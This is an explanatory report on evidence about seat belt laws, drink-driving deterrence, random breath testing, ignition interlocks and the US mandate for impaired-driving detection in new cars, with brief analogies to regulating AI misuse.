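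An 8.7% fall is slightly less than one would expect. Wagenaar and colleagues cite research that a belt reduces the risk of death by 30% to 50%, and belt use in most of these states rose from about 16% to 45%. Suppose 100 people would die if nobody wore a belt, and belts prevent half of such deaths. Deaths would then fall from 92 when 16% of people wear belts to 77.5 when 45% do, a drop of 16%. If belts prevent only 30% of deaths, the expected drop is 9%. Wagenaar and colleagues point out that the drivers most likely to have a serious crash are the least likely to buckle up, so safer drivers are the first to comply with a law. Another possibility is that newly belted drivers became less careful.

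### Britain's 1983 law

Britain made belts compulsory in the front seats of cars and light vans on 31 January 1983. The law was at first a three-year experiment, according to *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation*. In surveys collected by Wagenaar and colleagues, wearing rates rose from 43% to 90% or more, so the British law raised belt use faster and further than the American laws did.

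*The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986) analyses monthly casualties with a structural time-series model, which divides a series into an underlying level that can drift over time, a seasonal pattern, the influence of other factors, and random variation. The model represents the law as a variable that is 0 before it took effect and 1 afterwards, and the estimated size of that step is the law's effect. The data, listed in R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths*, include distance driven, the price of petrol, and separate casualty figures for drivers, front-seat passengers and rear-seat passengers. In a 1985 version of the work for the government, Harvey and Durbin estimated that deaths had fallen by 18% among drivers and 25% among front-seat passengers.

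Britain also introduced new drink-driving rules in May 1983 and kept learner motorcyclists off larger machines from that February. Broughton (1990), in *Trends in Drink/Driving Revealed by Recent Road Accident Data*, tried to separate the effects of the three measures. He attributed the extra fall in casualties between 10 pm and 4 am to the drink-driving rules, which should matter most during those hours. After also subtracting the effect on motorcyclists, he estimated that belts accounted for 372 of the 491 deaths avoided in the first year. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 45 more deaths to 755 fewer, because each subtraction adds uncertainty. The evidence is firmer when serious injuries are included. Belts spared an estimated 6,120 people from death or serious injury, with an interval of 2,750 to 9,260.

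### Comparing all the states

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) studied all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 1983 to 1997. Unlike most earlier researchers, they had data on belt use in each state, so they could separately estimate how much the laws raised belt use and how much belt use reduced deaths.

The second step, measuring how belt use affects deaths, is harder. In a simple comparison between states, a 10% increase in belt use goes with about 1% *more* deaths per mile among vehicle occupants, because more people buckle up where driving is dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state only with itself over time, the same increase went with about 0.5% fewer deaths. But a state might still promote belts in response to a bad year, which would distort this comparison. Cohen and Einav therefore used only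 the part of the change in belt use that the laws could explain (a method called instrumental variables), and the estimate became 1.3% fewer deaths.

This method works only if the laws affected deaths through belt use alone and if states did not pass them because deaths were rising. Cohen and Einav argue that legislative calendars and disputes over individual rights largely determined when states passed the laws. But if states often ran wider safety campaigns alongside their new laws, the method would attribute some of the campaigns' effect to belts.

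Raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year by one estimate, and 5,536 by the government's.

The effect of seat belt laws depended heavily on how police could enforce them. Under primary enforcement, police may stop a driver for not wearing a belt. Under secondary enforcement, they may issue a fine only if they have stopped the driver for something else. Cohen and Einav found that laws with secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and laws with primary enforcement by about 22. Opponents feared that police would use primary enforcement as an excuse to stop Black drivers. Cohen and Einav reject this concern in a footnote that mentions statistical studies but cites none.

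*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. It also used a newer statistical method, because the older one can give wrong estimates when a law's effect grows over time or differs between states. Primary laws still reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and nearly disappeared with the newer method.

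The benefit of upgrading from secondary to primary enforcement, as 21 states did between 1998 and 2019, is less clear. When Anderson and colleagues estimated the effect of upgrades separately, they found little further fall in deaths. When they grouped all primary laws, they found that deaths fell by about 5% in the first year and almost 9% after four years or more. In January 2022, 34 states had primary enforcement and 15 had secondary. New Hampshire still has no belt law for adults. AAA Northeast puts national belt use at about 92%.

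An officer can see from the roadside whether a driver is wearing a belt. This advantage of primary enforcement would be hard to reproduce for AI, because most people use a chatbot or an image generator in private.

### Do protected drivers take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers had responded to safety rules by taking more risks. He reasoned that risky driving has benefits, such as a quicker journey, and that people do more of it when a crash is less likely to hurt them. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

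Peltzman studied the equipment that the government made compulsory in the 1960s, including belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that it had not reduced deaths. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* describes him as concluding that more deaths among people outside vehicles cancelled the gains inside them, and disputes both the finding and the theory. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the direct benefit of the equipment was much larger.

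Wearing laws allow a better test of risk-taking by belted drivers than the introduction of belts did, because the laws increased many drivers' protection within months and gave pedestrians none. If belted drivers take more risks, more pedestrians should die after a law takes effect. If the safest drivers are the first to comply, pedestrian deaths should not rise. The test can therefore help show why belt laws have saved fewer lives than the simplest calculations suggest.

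The early British results supported Peltzman. A government report in 1985 found that pedestrian casualties had risen 4% to 7%, and Cohen and Einav list Harvey and Durbin among the researchers who found more deaths among people outside cars. Broughton, with several more years of data, found no significant change. Pedestrian deaths between 4 am and 10 pm seemed to have risen 5%, but deaths and serious injuries together had fallen 3%, and more reckless driving would be unlikely to produce both. He concluded that the government's analysis had mistaken a bend in the long-term trend for an effect of the law, because it assumed the trend was a straight line. That criticism applies less to Harvey and Durbin, whose model let the underlying level drift.

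The American evidence mostly goes against Peltzman. Wagenaar and colleagues found no change in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and Cohen and Einav found no significant effect on the same groups. Anderson and colleagues, who left out motorcyclists, also found no effect in their main results, but a few of their alternative calculations showed an increase. For example, when they gave more weight to states with larger populations, upgrades to primary enforcement were associated with more deaths outside vehicles in three of four versions.

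The clearest support for risk compensation comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same on average. But racing drivers win by going as close to the limit as they dare, so they have much more to gain from using extra safety to go faster than someone driving to work does.

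Risk compensation would have to be very strong to cancel the benefit of a wearing law. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. If a law reduced occupant deaths by 8%, or 2,800, deaths among the others would have to rise by 56% to cancel this. The upper end of Broughton's range for daytime pedestrian deaths is a 15% rise. However, the studies are not precise enough to exclude a rise of a few per cent, which would still be unfair to pedestrians because they would bear a new risk without gaining any protection.

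## When did drink-driving laws deter people, and when did they fail?

Police can't see alcohol in a driver's blood from the roadside, as they can an unfastened seat belt. For decades this made drink-driving hard to prove. Early laws banned driving while drunk or "under the influence", so prosecutors had to persuade a court that alcohol had impaired the driver. Ross (1981), in *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver*, an international survey written for NHTSA, calls such laws "classical" and describes how governments replaced them.

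### How a number made the offence provable

Practical methods of measuring blood alcohol appeared in the 1920s. Experiments then showed that judgment and skill suffer well before a person looks drunk, and crash studies showed that the risk rises steeply above a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of about 0.05. *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that each additional 0.02 multiplies the odds of a fatal injury by 1.74. On that estimate, a driver at 0.05 has about four times the odds of a sober driver (1.74^2.5), and a driver at 0.08 has about nine times the odds (1.74^4).

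A per se limit defines the offence by this measurement. Anyone who drives above the limit is guilty, however well they drive. Norway adopted such a law in 1936 and Sweden in 1941.

Britain began using blood tests in drink-driving cases before it set a legal alcohol limit. From 1962 courts could consider a blood test, but no law defined what result counted as impairment. Courts usually used a very cautious table to convert the result into an estimate of how much the driver had drunk, and sympathetic juries acquitted people with very high readings. Drivers could also refuse the test without a penalty for the refusal itself. The Road Safety Act of 1967 set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, or 0.08, and punished drivers who refused a test as if they had failed it. A driver who failed a roadside breath test took a second one at the police station and then gave a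 blood sample, which was used as evidence in court.

Defence lawyers began to challenge the procedure. One court held that police could not test a man they had chased home because he was no longer a driver when he got there. In another case, the officer had no test kit, and the driver's voluntary 160-yard walk towards the police station spoiled the evidence. Some drivers drank from a hip flask after a crash and blamed the reading on that drink. Courts still convicted the vast majority of those charged.

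A per se limit is a crude rule, since some people over the limit drive tolerably and some under it are dangerous. It is defensible because BAC predicts crashes well and a machine can measure it. Few kinds of AI misuse have a comparable measure. A sexual deepfake of a real person may itself be evidence of misuse, but a fraudster's request for a polite letter from a bank looks much like an honest request.

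### Certainty, speed and severity

Deterrence means preventing offences through fear of punishment. In the standard theory, punishment deters more people when they believe it is more certain, quicker and more severe. Deterrence depends more on these beliefs than on actual enforcement, so a crackdown deters nobody until people hear about it, and publicity may deter people even if the police do nothing new.

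The risk of being caught was tiny when Ross was writing. He reproduces a 1978 estimate that an American driver impaired by alcohol had a 0.00044 chance of arrest on any one trip, or about 1 in 2,270. About 70% of arrests led to a conviction. With an illustrative fine of $1,000, the expected fine for a drunken trip was 0.00044 × 0.70 × $1,000, or about 31 cents.

| Chance of arrest per trip | Fine on conviction | Expected fine per trip |
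|---|---|---|
| 0.00044 | $1,000 | $0.31 |
| 0.00044 | $2,000 | $0.62 |
| 0.00044 | $10,000 | $3.08 |
| 0.01 | $1,000 | $7.00 |

The fine would have to be about $65,000 for the expected fine to equal a $20 taxi fare. A year without a licence may cost a driver much more than $1,000, but that cost has to be multiplied by the same small probability.

In this calculation, a higher fine can make up for a lower chance of arrest, so a large enough fine would deter a driver who did the calculation. In practice, most people could not pay such a fine, and many would treat a 1 in 2,270 chance of arrest as zero. Harsher penalties can also make punishment less certain. Ross found no sign that harsher penalties alone reduced drink-driving in Chicago or in an Australian town that the research calls "Traffictown". The apparent changes there could have come from officials under-reporting offences or charging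 people with something else.

Almost nothing is known about how the speed of punishment affects drink-driving. When governments tried to punish drivers sooner, they also changed how likely or how severe the punishment was, so nobody could isolate the effect of timing.

### Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967

The British Act, which took effect on 9 October 1967, was a good test of whether the certainty of punishment deters drivers, because it did not change the main penalty. A one-year driving ban had been mandatory since 1962. The Act was weaker than its supporters had wanted because the government dropped random testing after objections about civil liberties. Police could test a driver only after a crash or a moving traffic offence, or if they suspected drinking.

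Ross studied the law with an interrupted time series. As Harvey and Durbin did for the British seat belt law, he looked for a change, starting when the law took effect, that trend, season and chance would not explain. He then compared hours when many drivers have been drinking with hours when few have. On weekend nights, deaths and serious injuries fell by 66% between September and October 1967, after adjustment for the season. They hardly changed during weekday commuting hours, which suggests that safer cars or better hospitals did not cause the weekend fall, since those would have helped commuters too.

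In surveys, the share of British drivers who admitted to drinking and driving fell from 60% to 48%, and the share of pub drinkers who went home by car fell from 49% to 37%. Britons did not drive less or buy less alcohol, so many apparently kept drinking and found another way home.

The 66% figure compares one month with the next and covers only the worst hours of the week, so it overstates the overall effect on road deaths. Yearly figures for deaths between 10 pm and 4 am show a smaller effect that faded over time. The last column below compares the ratio of night deaths to other deaths with its level before the Act, calculated from the percentages Ross reports.

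| Year | Share of road deaths between 10 pm and 4 am | Change in ratio since 1966–67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 28.3% | – |
| 1967–68 | 21.3% | −31% |
| 1968–69 | 22.5% | −26% |
| 1969–70 | 24.3% | −19% |
| 1970–71 | 25.0% | −16% |
| 1971–72 | 25.7% | −12% |
| 1972–73 | 26.2% | −10% |

About two-thirds of the initial effect had disappeared within six years. Among drivers killed in crashes, the share over the legal alcohol limit fell from 32% in the first nine months of 1967 to 20% in 1968. It was back to 33% by 1973 and reached 38% in 1975.

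A 1984 reanalysis added monthly traffic, rainfall and alcohol consumption to the model and confirmed that the Act had significantly reduced casualties. It also found that the Act explained only 2.7% of the variance in monthly casualties, against 48.8% for miles driven and rainfall. A law can have a substantial effect and still explain little of the month-to-month variance, because traffic and rainfall change every month, while the law changed only once. But with so much variation from other causes, anyone who looked only at total casualties could easily miss a law's effect.

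### Why the effect faded

Ross thinks drivers had overestimated their chance of being caught and gradually learned that it was lower. In 1970 British police carried out about one breath test for every two million miles driven. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year could expect a test once in 200 years, although the odds were higher for drunk drivers because police chose whom to test. The deterrent weakened even though the risk of being caught was growing, with tests rising from about 3,000 a month in 1967 to 7,000 or 8,000 by early 1971.

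This fits the theory, but Ross had no surveys of how likely drivers thought they were to be caught, and he calls his explanation speculative. A British official blamed the later rise in casualties on wider trends such as rising alcohol consumption. Ross replies that casualties had first fallen without any fall in drinking. That shows people can separate drinking from driving, but heavier drinking could still partly explain the later rise.

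A local experiment gives his explanation more support. For a week in July 1975, the chief constable of Cheshire, William Kelsall, had his officers breath-test drivers at night whenever they investigated a crash or a traffic offence. They carried out 284 tests, compared with 31 in the same period a year earlier, but the tests got no publicity and serious crashes did not fall. In September he repeated the exercise for almost a month. This time the public found out, motoring organisations and local politicians protested, and serious crashes fell significantly. However, a single week of testing might have had an effect too small to show up in one county's monthly figures.

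New Zealand's experience is more ambiguous. After it adopted a compulsory blood test and an absolute limit in 1969, it prosecuted drink-drivers at about three times Britain's rate per vehicle. Fatal crashes fell by only 6%, which could have been chance. Paul Hurst, who evaluated the law, concluded that it had nothing like the immediate effect of Britain's. Ross interprets the same figures as a small, temporary success and suggests that the publicity was too gentle, since it stressed social values and made little attempt to frighten anyone. But almost any result would fit this interpretation, because a large fall in crashes could be credited to deterrence and a small one blamed on weak publicity.

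Ross found no adequate evidence that the original Scandinavian laws reduced drink-driving when they were introduced, though their reputation had encouraged other countries to copy them. Records from the time were too poor to show whether the laws had this effect.

### Roadblocks in France

*Deterrence of Drinking and Driving in France* (Ross, McCleary and Epperlein, 1982) examined a French law of July 1978 that went further than Britain's and for which a bereaved father had campaigned. France had had a 0.08 limit since 1970, but the new law let police test every driver who passed through a planned roadblock, even without suspicion. Drivers who were over the limit but driving normally could no longer count on going undetected.

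Ross and colleagues found a notable fall in deaths and injuries, but it did not last. According to Ross's wider survey, deterrence in France, as in Britain, declined even as the actual chance of being caught rose. The legal power to test anyone was therefore not enough to keep people from drinking and driving.

### Random breath testing in Australia

New South Wales used the same power on a far larger scale. Random breath testing, in which police test drivers without first seeing any sign of drinking, began there on 17 December 1982 with a huge publicity campaign. Police carried out about a million tests in the first year, in a state with three million licensed drivers. British police had carried out about 70,000 in 1970, in a country of some 58 million people.

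In *The Impact on Accidents of Random Breath Testing in New South Wales*, Homel, McKay and Henstridge analysed daily accidents from 1976 to 1992, controlling for rain, holidays, the day of the week, unemployment and other influences. They separated the effect of introducing random breath testing into an initial effect that could wear off and a permanent one. They also examined whether accidents fell when police tested more people in the years after testing began.

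Fatal accidents fell by an estimated 48% when random testing began, but this effect lasted only a few months. A simpler comparison with the previous three years found a 22% fall. The 48% estimate is suspiciously large, because research in many countries had linked alcohol to nearly half of road deaths. Random testing would have had to prevent almost all of those crashes, or make people drive more carefully in other ways too.

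Single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, fell by 24% at first, and the effect lasted for years. Daytime collisions between vehicles on school days, which seldom involve alcohol, fell by only 0.14%.

Testing also had a continuing effect. Homel and colleagues estimate that each additional 1,000 tests a day was associated with 6% fewer serious accidents and 12% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night. The effect on night-time crashes lasted about 15 months on average. Police began testing many more people in late 1987. By one estimate, the reduction in single-vehicle night crashes had shrunk to 3% by 1989 but was back to 22% by 1992. The recovery would probably have come sooner if drivers had responded to the extra testing at once. A weak economy can also reduce accidents, though the analysis took unemployment into account.

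Other states had different results. Tasmania tested drivers intensively from January 1983 but spent almost nothing on advertising. Serious accidents in the two regions studied fell by 24%, but the effect was no longer detectable after about three months. This might show that testing needs publicity, but those regions had fewer than two serious accidents a day, so a lasting benefit would have been hard to detect.

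Western Australia and Queensland introduced random testing in late 1988, after running programmes that came close to it. Those earlier programmes had cut serious accidents by an estimated 9% and 12%. Full random testing cut them by 13% and 19%, and neither effect appeared to fade by the end of 1992. However, the models for these two states were too simple to separate a temporary initial effect from a lasting one, so this is weaker evidence of a lasting effect than it seems.

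On this evidence, drink-driving laws can have a lasting effect if police keep testing enough people for drivers to notice. How much testing that takes is less clear. In New South Wales, more testing still brought benefits at several thousand tests a day, though each further increase brought smaller gains.

### The American drinking age and the 0.08 limit

American states lowered their blood alcohol limits from 0.10 to 0.08 at different times, which let researchers compare them. *None for the Road?* (Francesconi and James, 2021) summarises the two main estimates. Dee (2001) used data from 48 states from 1982 to 1998 and found that a 0.08 limit reduced fatal crash rates by 7.2%, or about 1,200 deaths a year. Eisenberg (2003) put the reduction at 3.1% and found that it might take several years to appear.

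The second study, which Francesconi and James say confirms the first, found an effect in the same direction but less than half as large. If 7.2% means 1,200 lives, 3.1% means about 500. As with belt laws, either estimate may include the effect of other measures that states adopted at the same time.

Unlike a BAC limit, the minimum drinking age makes alcohol harder for young people to get, and shops and bars do much of the checking. In the United States, Carpenter and Dobkin found that fatal crashes rise by about 15% when people turn 21, the legal drinking age. People just under and just over 21 are otherwise very similar, so this is good evidence that legal access to alcohol causes deaths. But some of the jump may come from people drinking heavily because they have only just been allowed to, in which case a lower drinking age would move part of the harm to younger people. The 15% is therefore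 not a reliable estimate of the share of young people's fatal crashes that the law prevents.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A Canadian study found a jump of about 17% at the legal drinking age. But when New Zealand lowered its drinking age from 20 to 18, Boes and Stillman found more alcohol-related hospital admissions but no increase in alcohol-related road accidents. Research in New South Wales reached a similar conclusion. The effect of a drinking age on road deaths therefore seems to vary by country, perhaps because young people drive more in some countries than in others.

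The United States also has "zero-tolerance" laws, which set much lower BAC limits for drivers under 21. Carpenter (2004) found that these reduced heavy drinking among young men but did not reduce drink-driving.

### Scotland's lower limit

On 5 December 2014, Scotland cut its blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05. For a man of average weight, this meant roughly one pint of beer with a meal instead of two. The penalties did not change, and England and Wales kept the old limit, which made them a natural comparison group.

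Haghpanahan and colleagues compared weekly crash rates in Scotland with those in England and Wales from 2013 to 2016, using automatic traffic counters to adjust for the amount of driving. Scotland's crash rate did not change significantly after it cut its drink-drive limit. It rose by 7% relative to England and Wales because the rate there fell. A stricter limit seems unlikely to cause crashes, so the trends probably differed slightly for other reasons. For serious and fatal crashes, the plausible effects ranged from an 8% fall to a 17% rise relative to England and Wales, so a small benefit is still possible.

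Francesconi and James used data from 378 local authorities because they thought national totals could hide important local differences. They compared Scottish areas with English and Welsh ones in three ways, including one comparison near the border and one against a weighted mix of areas that had resembled Scotland before the change. None of the three comparisons showed a fall in any kind of crash, including those recorded as involving alcohol.

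Both studies attribute the new limit's failure to weak enforcement. Scotland did not introduce random breath testing, and the publicity campaign that accompanied the change did not continue in later years. Francesconi and James add that buses and taxis did not become cheaper or easier to find. They also estimate that crashes increase only slightly as blood alcohol rises from 0.05 to 0.08, so the new limit might have achieved little even if every driver in that range had obeyed it. Drivers far above the old limit were already breaking the law, and the new limit gave them no additional reason to stop.

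Neither study tested whether stricter enforcement would have changed the results, and some evidence suggests that enforcement isn't the whole explanation. Haghpanahan and colleagues cite research on New South Wales and Queensland, which both cut their limits from 0.08 to 0.05 in the early 1980s, before they had random testing. Fatal accidents fell by 8% in New South Wales and 18% in Queensland. One possible reason these results differ from those of the two studies is that drink-driving was more common and more acceptable then, so a new limit had more behaviour to change. A study of 15 European countries found 7.4% fewer deaths per distance driven with a limit of 0.05 or lower, but after accounting for random breath testing, the difference fell to 4.3% and was no longer statistically significant.

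### Plans for England and Wales

England and Wales may follow Scotland in lowering the drink-drive limit to 0.05. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Road Safety Strategy plans to reduce drink-drive limit* (2026) reported in January that the government planned this change, and cited a report in *The Times* that new drivers would have a limit of 0.02. The Department for Transport's public consultation *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026), which covered drink-driving, closed on 11 May. In late November the government was still preparing its response, according to Road Safety GB's *RAC urges Government to introduce alcolocks for repeat drink-drive offenders*, so the limit remains 0.08.

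In *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders*, James and Francesconi respond to the plan by calling for more enforcement and for measures aimed at the most dangerous drivers. Testing is still highly seasonal. *Drink-drivers at double the risk of being breathalysed in December* (Jervis, 2026) reported that police breathalysed more than 34,000 people in December 2025, twice the monthly figure for April to November. Such a Christmas campaign resembles the Cheshire crackdown more than the year-round testing in New South Wales.

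The RAC, a British motoring organisation, found that courts had convicted thousands of drivers of drink-driving three or more times. Its head of policy, Simon Williams, argues that a lower alcohol limit alone will not stop these drivers, who kept driving drunk after earlier convictions.

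## Can a device stop a drunk driver?

The threat of punishment works least well on people who still drive drunk after a conviction. An ignition interlock keeps the car from starting if the driver has been drinking, so it does not depend on changing the driver's mind.

### How an interlock works

The driver blows into a handset connected to the car's starter. A fuel cell in the handset produces an electric current from any alcohol in the breath, and more alcohol produces a stronger current. If the reading is above a set level, the car won't start. American states usually set that level at around 0.02, below the 0.08 limit for driving.

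The driver must also blow at random intervals during the trip. This makes it harder for a sober friend to start the car and hand it over, or for the driver to drink on the way. If the driver fails a test on the road, the device records the failure and may sound the horn until the driver pulls over. It does not cut the engine, since stopping a car in traffic could cause a crash. A service centre downloads the records regularly and can report failures to the authorities.

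An ignition interlock costs less than $4 a day on average, according to *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn't ready*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. But an interlock controls only one car, and an offender can borrow another. Many convicted drivers, and perhaps most, don't install the interlock a court has ordered, according to the commentary, which cites the National Conference of State Legislatures.

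### The Maryland trials

Offenders who accept an interlock may be more determined to stay sober than those who avoid one, so comparing the two groups could overstate the device's effect. In *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers with Multiple Alcohol Offenses*, Beck, Rauch and colleagues (1999) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,387 Maryland drivers to an interlock programme or the usual treatment. All the drivers had several alcohol offences and were eligible to get their licences back. Over the next year, 2.4% of the interlock group committed an alcohol-related traffic offence, compared with 6.7% of the others, a reduction of about 64%.

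These figures include only offences police detected, a tiny share of drunken trips. The 64% is still a fair estimate if police were equally likely to catch offenders in both groups.

The benefit may not last once the device is removed. *Alcohol Ignition Interlock Programmes for Reducing Drink Driving Recidivism* (Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy, 2004), a review of this trial and several non-randomised studies, found no evidence that interlocks reduced offending after their removal. In a second Maryland trial, however, Rauch and colleagues (2011) assigned 1,927 drivers to a two-year interlock restriction or to a control group. The interlock group's risk of an alcohol-related traffic offence was 36% lower during those two years and 26% lower in the next two.

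A longer restriction might give people time to form new habits, but the two trials differed in other ways, so they can't show that the extra year caused the difference in results. Some states are more cautious and remove the interlock only after the driver has gone several months without failing a test.

### States that require interlocks for every offender

Some American states require an interlock after any drink-driving conviction, others only for repeat offenders or people with very high readings. Kaufman and Wiebe (2016), in *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States*, found 15% fewer alcohol-involved crash deaths where the requirement covered all offenders. McGinty, Tung and colleagues (2017), in *Ignition Interlock Laws*, used data from 1982 to 2013 and found a 7% reduction in fatal crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol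 level above 0.08%.

The 15% figure is hard to explain by the devices alone. In federal crash records, fewer than one in ten drunk drivers in fatal crashes had a drink-driving conviction from the previous few years. Even a perfect interlock in every convicted driver's car could prevent only about a tenth of the deaths, and many of those drivers never install one. Either the laws also deterred people who had no conviction and wanted to avoid an interlock, or other measures in the same states caused some of the reduction. The 7% estimate is more plausible, though it too would require high compliance or a wider deterrent effect.

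### Daily testing in South Dakota

In 2005 South Dakota began 24/7 Sobriety, a programme that monitors the offender instead of the car. Courts order people with alcohol-related offences, many of them repeat drink-drivers, to stop drinking altogether. Most participants take a breath test every morning and evening, often at a sheriff's office, and others wear a bracelet that detects alcohol in sweat. Anyone who fails a test goes straight to jail, usually for a day or two.

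A British driver in 1970 could expect a breath test about once in 200 years, whereas someone on this programme takes two a day, or about 730 a year. Participants turned up and passed more than 99% of the time, but a 1% failure rate would still mean one missed or failed test every 50 days.

Counties joined the programme at different times, so Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues (2013) could compare arrests before and after each county joined. In *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations*, they found that repeat drink-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%. An interlock probably wouldn't affect domestic violence, since it leaves people free to drink at home. The evidence on crashes was mixed.

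The programme made punishment both more certain and quicker, so its results can't show which mattered more. They do suggest that a short jail term can deter people if they are almost sure to serve it. But the method works only for offenders a court has already identified, because no state could test every driver twice a day.

### The 2021 mandate

In 2021 Congress ordered a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard requiring every new car to have technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The mandate began as the HALT Drunk Driving Act and became section 24220 of that year's infrastructure law. The technology may measure blood alcohol, monitor how the person drives, or do both. It must be passive, meaning that the driver does not have to blow into anything.

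NHTSA missed the 15 November 2024 deadline for the final rule. In its December 2024 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, the agency said it had reviewed 331 detection technologies and found no commercially available product that could identify alcohol impairment while someone was driving. A breath sensor from a research partnership that NHTSA and the car industry began in 2008 was due to be ready for licensing by the end of 2025. Carmakers would then need 18 to 24 months to build it into vehicles.

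The next report, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (February 2026), gave no timetable for a rule and described the sensors as not yet ready for cars sold to the public. Cameras that watch the driver are becoming common, but most look for drowsiness or inattention. NHTSA found one announcement of a plan to bring camera-based alcohol detection to production cars.

NHTSA also has to write a test that gives every carmaker a clear pass or fail. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car has a passive alcohol sensor to try it on. The agency faced a similar problem in court in the 1970s.

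Besides immature technology, NHTSA's backlog and shrinking staff are likely reasons for the delay. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered the agency to write 22 rules. By 2022 it had completed six, all late. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

### How many sober drivers would it stop?

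Drunken trips are rare compared with sober ones, so even a very accurate detector would stop many sober drivers. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or about one trip in 1,800.

A detector that is right 99.9% of the time with both sober and impaired drivers would stop about 127 million impaired trips and miss 127,000. It would also stop 0.1% of the remaining 226.9 billion trips, or about 227 million, so 64% of its 354 million stops would be false positives. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

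| Accuracy for both groups | Sober trips stopped | Impaired trips stopped | Share of interventions that are false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.27 billion | 126 million | 95% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127 million | 64% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 127 million | 15% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 127 million | 2% |

NHTSA gives a much lower figure for 99.9% accuracy. It expects "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, including drunk drivers the system misses, but doesn't show how it calculated this. With NHTSA's own inputs, the system would have to be roughly 99.99% accurate or better to make so few errors.

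The inputs are rough. The number of trips is for 2022. The estimate of impaired episodes is for 2020, when the pandemic reduced driving, and it relies on what people admit in surveys. If the true number of impaired episodes were twice as high, false positives would make up 47% of interventions instead of 64%, but the number of false positives would hardly change.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that every sober driver is equally likely to trigger a false positive. A sensor that measures alcohol should make most of its mistakes with people just under the limit, and few drivers are in that range on any given trip. Someone who has drunk nothing might almost never be wrongly flagged. Cameras could make that mistake more often, because a tired driver may look drunk. The same difficulty arises in any search for something rare, including chatbot safeguards that look for users in danger.

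Whether 227 million false positives would be too many also depends on how much harm each one does. NHTSA estimates that deaths in crashes caused by alcohol cost society about $165 billion in 2023. If the technology prevented all those deaths, each false positive could do about $730 of harm on average before the total harm outweighed the benefit, leaving aside the price of the equipment. Waiting a minute for a second test does far less harm than that, but being unable to drive to hospital, or away from a violent partner, could do far more.

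This calculation favours the technology by assuming that it would prevent every death, which no real system would do. It also leaves out public anger, which ended the seat-belt interlock in 1974. At 99.9% accuracy, someone who makes 1,000 sober trips a year could expect the car to treat them as drunk about once.

Safety also depends on what the car does after it detects impairment. Keeping a parked car from moving is fairly safe, but a system that detects impairment from how someone drives can act only once the car is on the road. NHTSA warned in 2024 that a car stopping in its lane might be hit from behind or leave a drunk person stranded somewhere unfamiliar.

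### Why convicted drivers are an easier case

An interlock for convicted drivers avoids most of this problem because the people who have to use it are much more likely to drive drunk. Suppose they would be drunk on one trip in 50. In 100,000 trips, a device with 99.9% accuracy would stop 1,998 of the 2,000 drunken trips and 98 of the 98,000 sober ones. Fewer than 5% of the trips it stopped would be sober, compared with 64% for the general public. The one-in-50 figure is only an illustration, but sober trips would still make up less than half of those stopped if these drivers were drunk on one trip in 500.

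Measurement is also easier when someone blows into a handset, because the sensor gets a concentrated sample of their breath. A passive sensor has to pick up the driver's breath in a cabin that may also contain a drunk passenger. A convicted driver who gets a false reading can wait and blow again, and the inconvenience is easier to justify to them than to a driver who has never broken the law.

Reason Foundation concludes that making convicted drivers install their interlocks should take priority over the mandate for all new cars. This would probably save lives sooner, since the devices already exist and NHTSA describes them as proven for this group. But it would not affect the large majority of drunk drivers in fatal crashes, who have no recent conviction. Only a measure that covers everyone, such as random breath testing or a detector in every car, can reach those drivers before their first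 offence.

### The "kill switch" objection

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". Representative Scott Perry introduced a bill to repeal the mandate, citing privacy and cost (McGreevy, 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*). Some critics fear that the government or a hacker could disable a car remotely.

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, rejects this description. It points out that the law does not authorise remote shutdown, location tracking, or government access to driving data (MADD, 2026). Reason Foundation opposes the mandate but agrees that nobody is designing the passive systems to allow remote shutdown.

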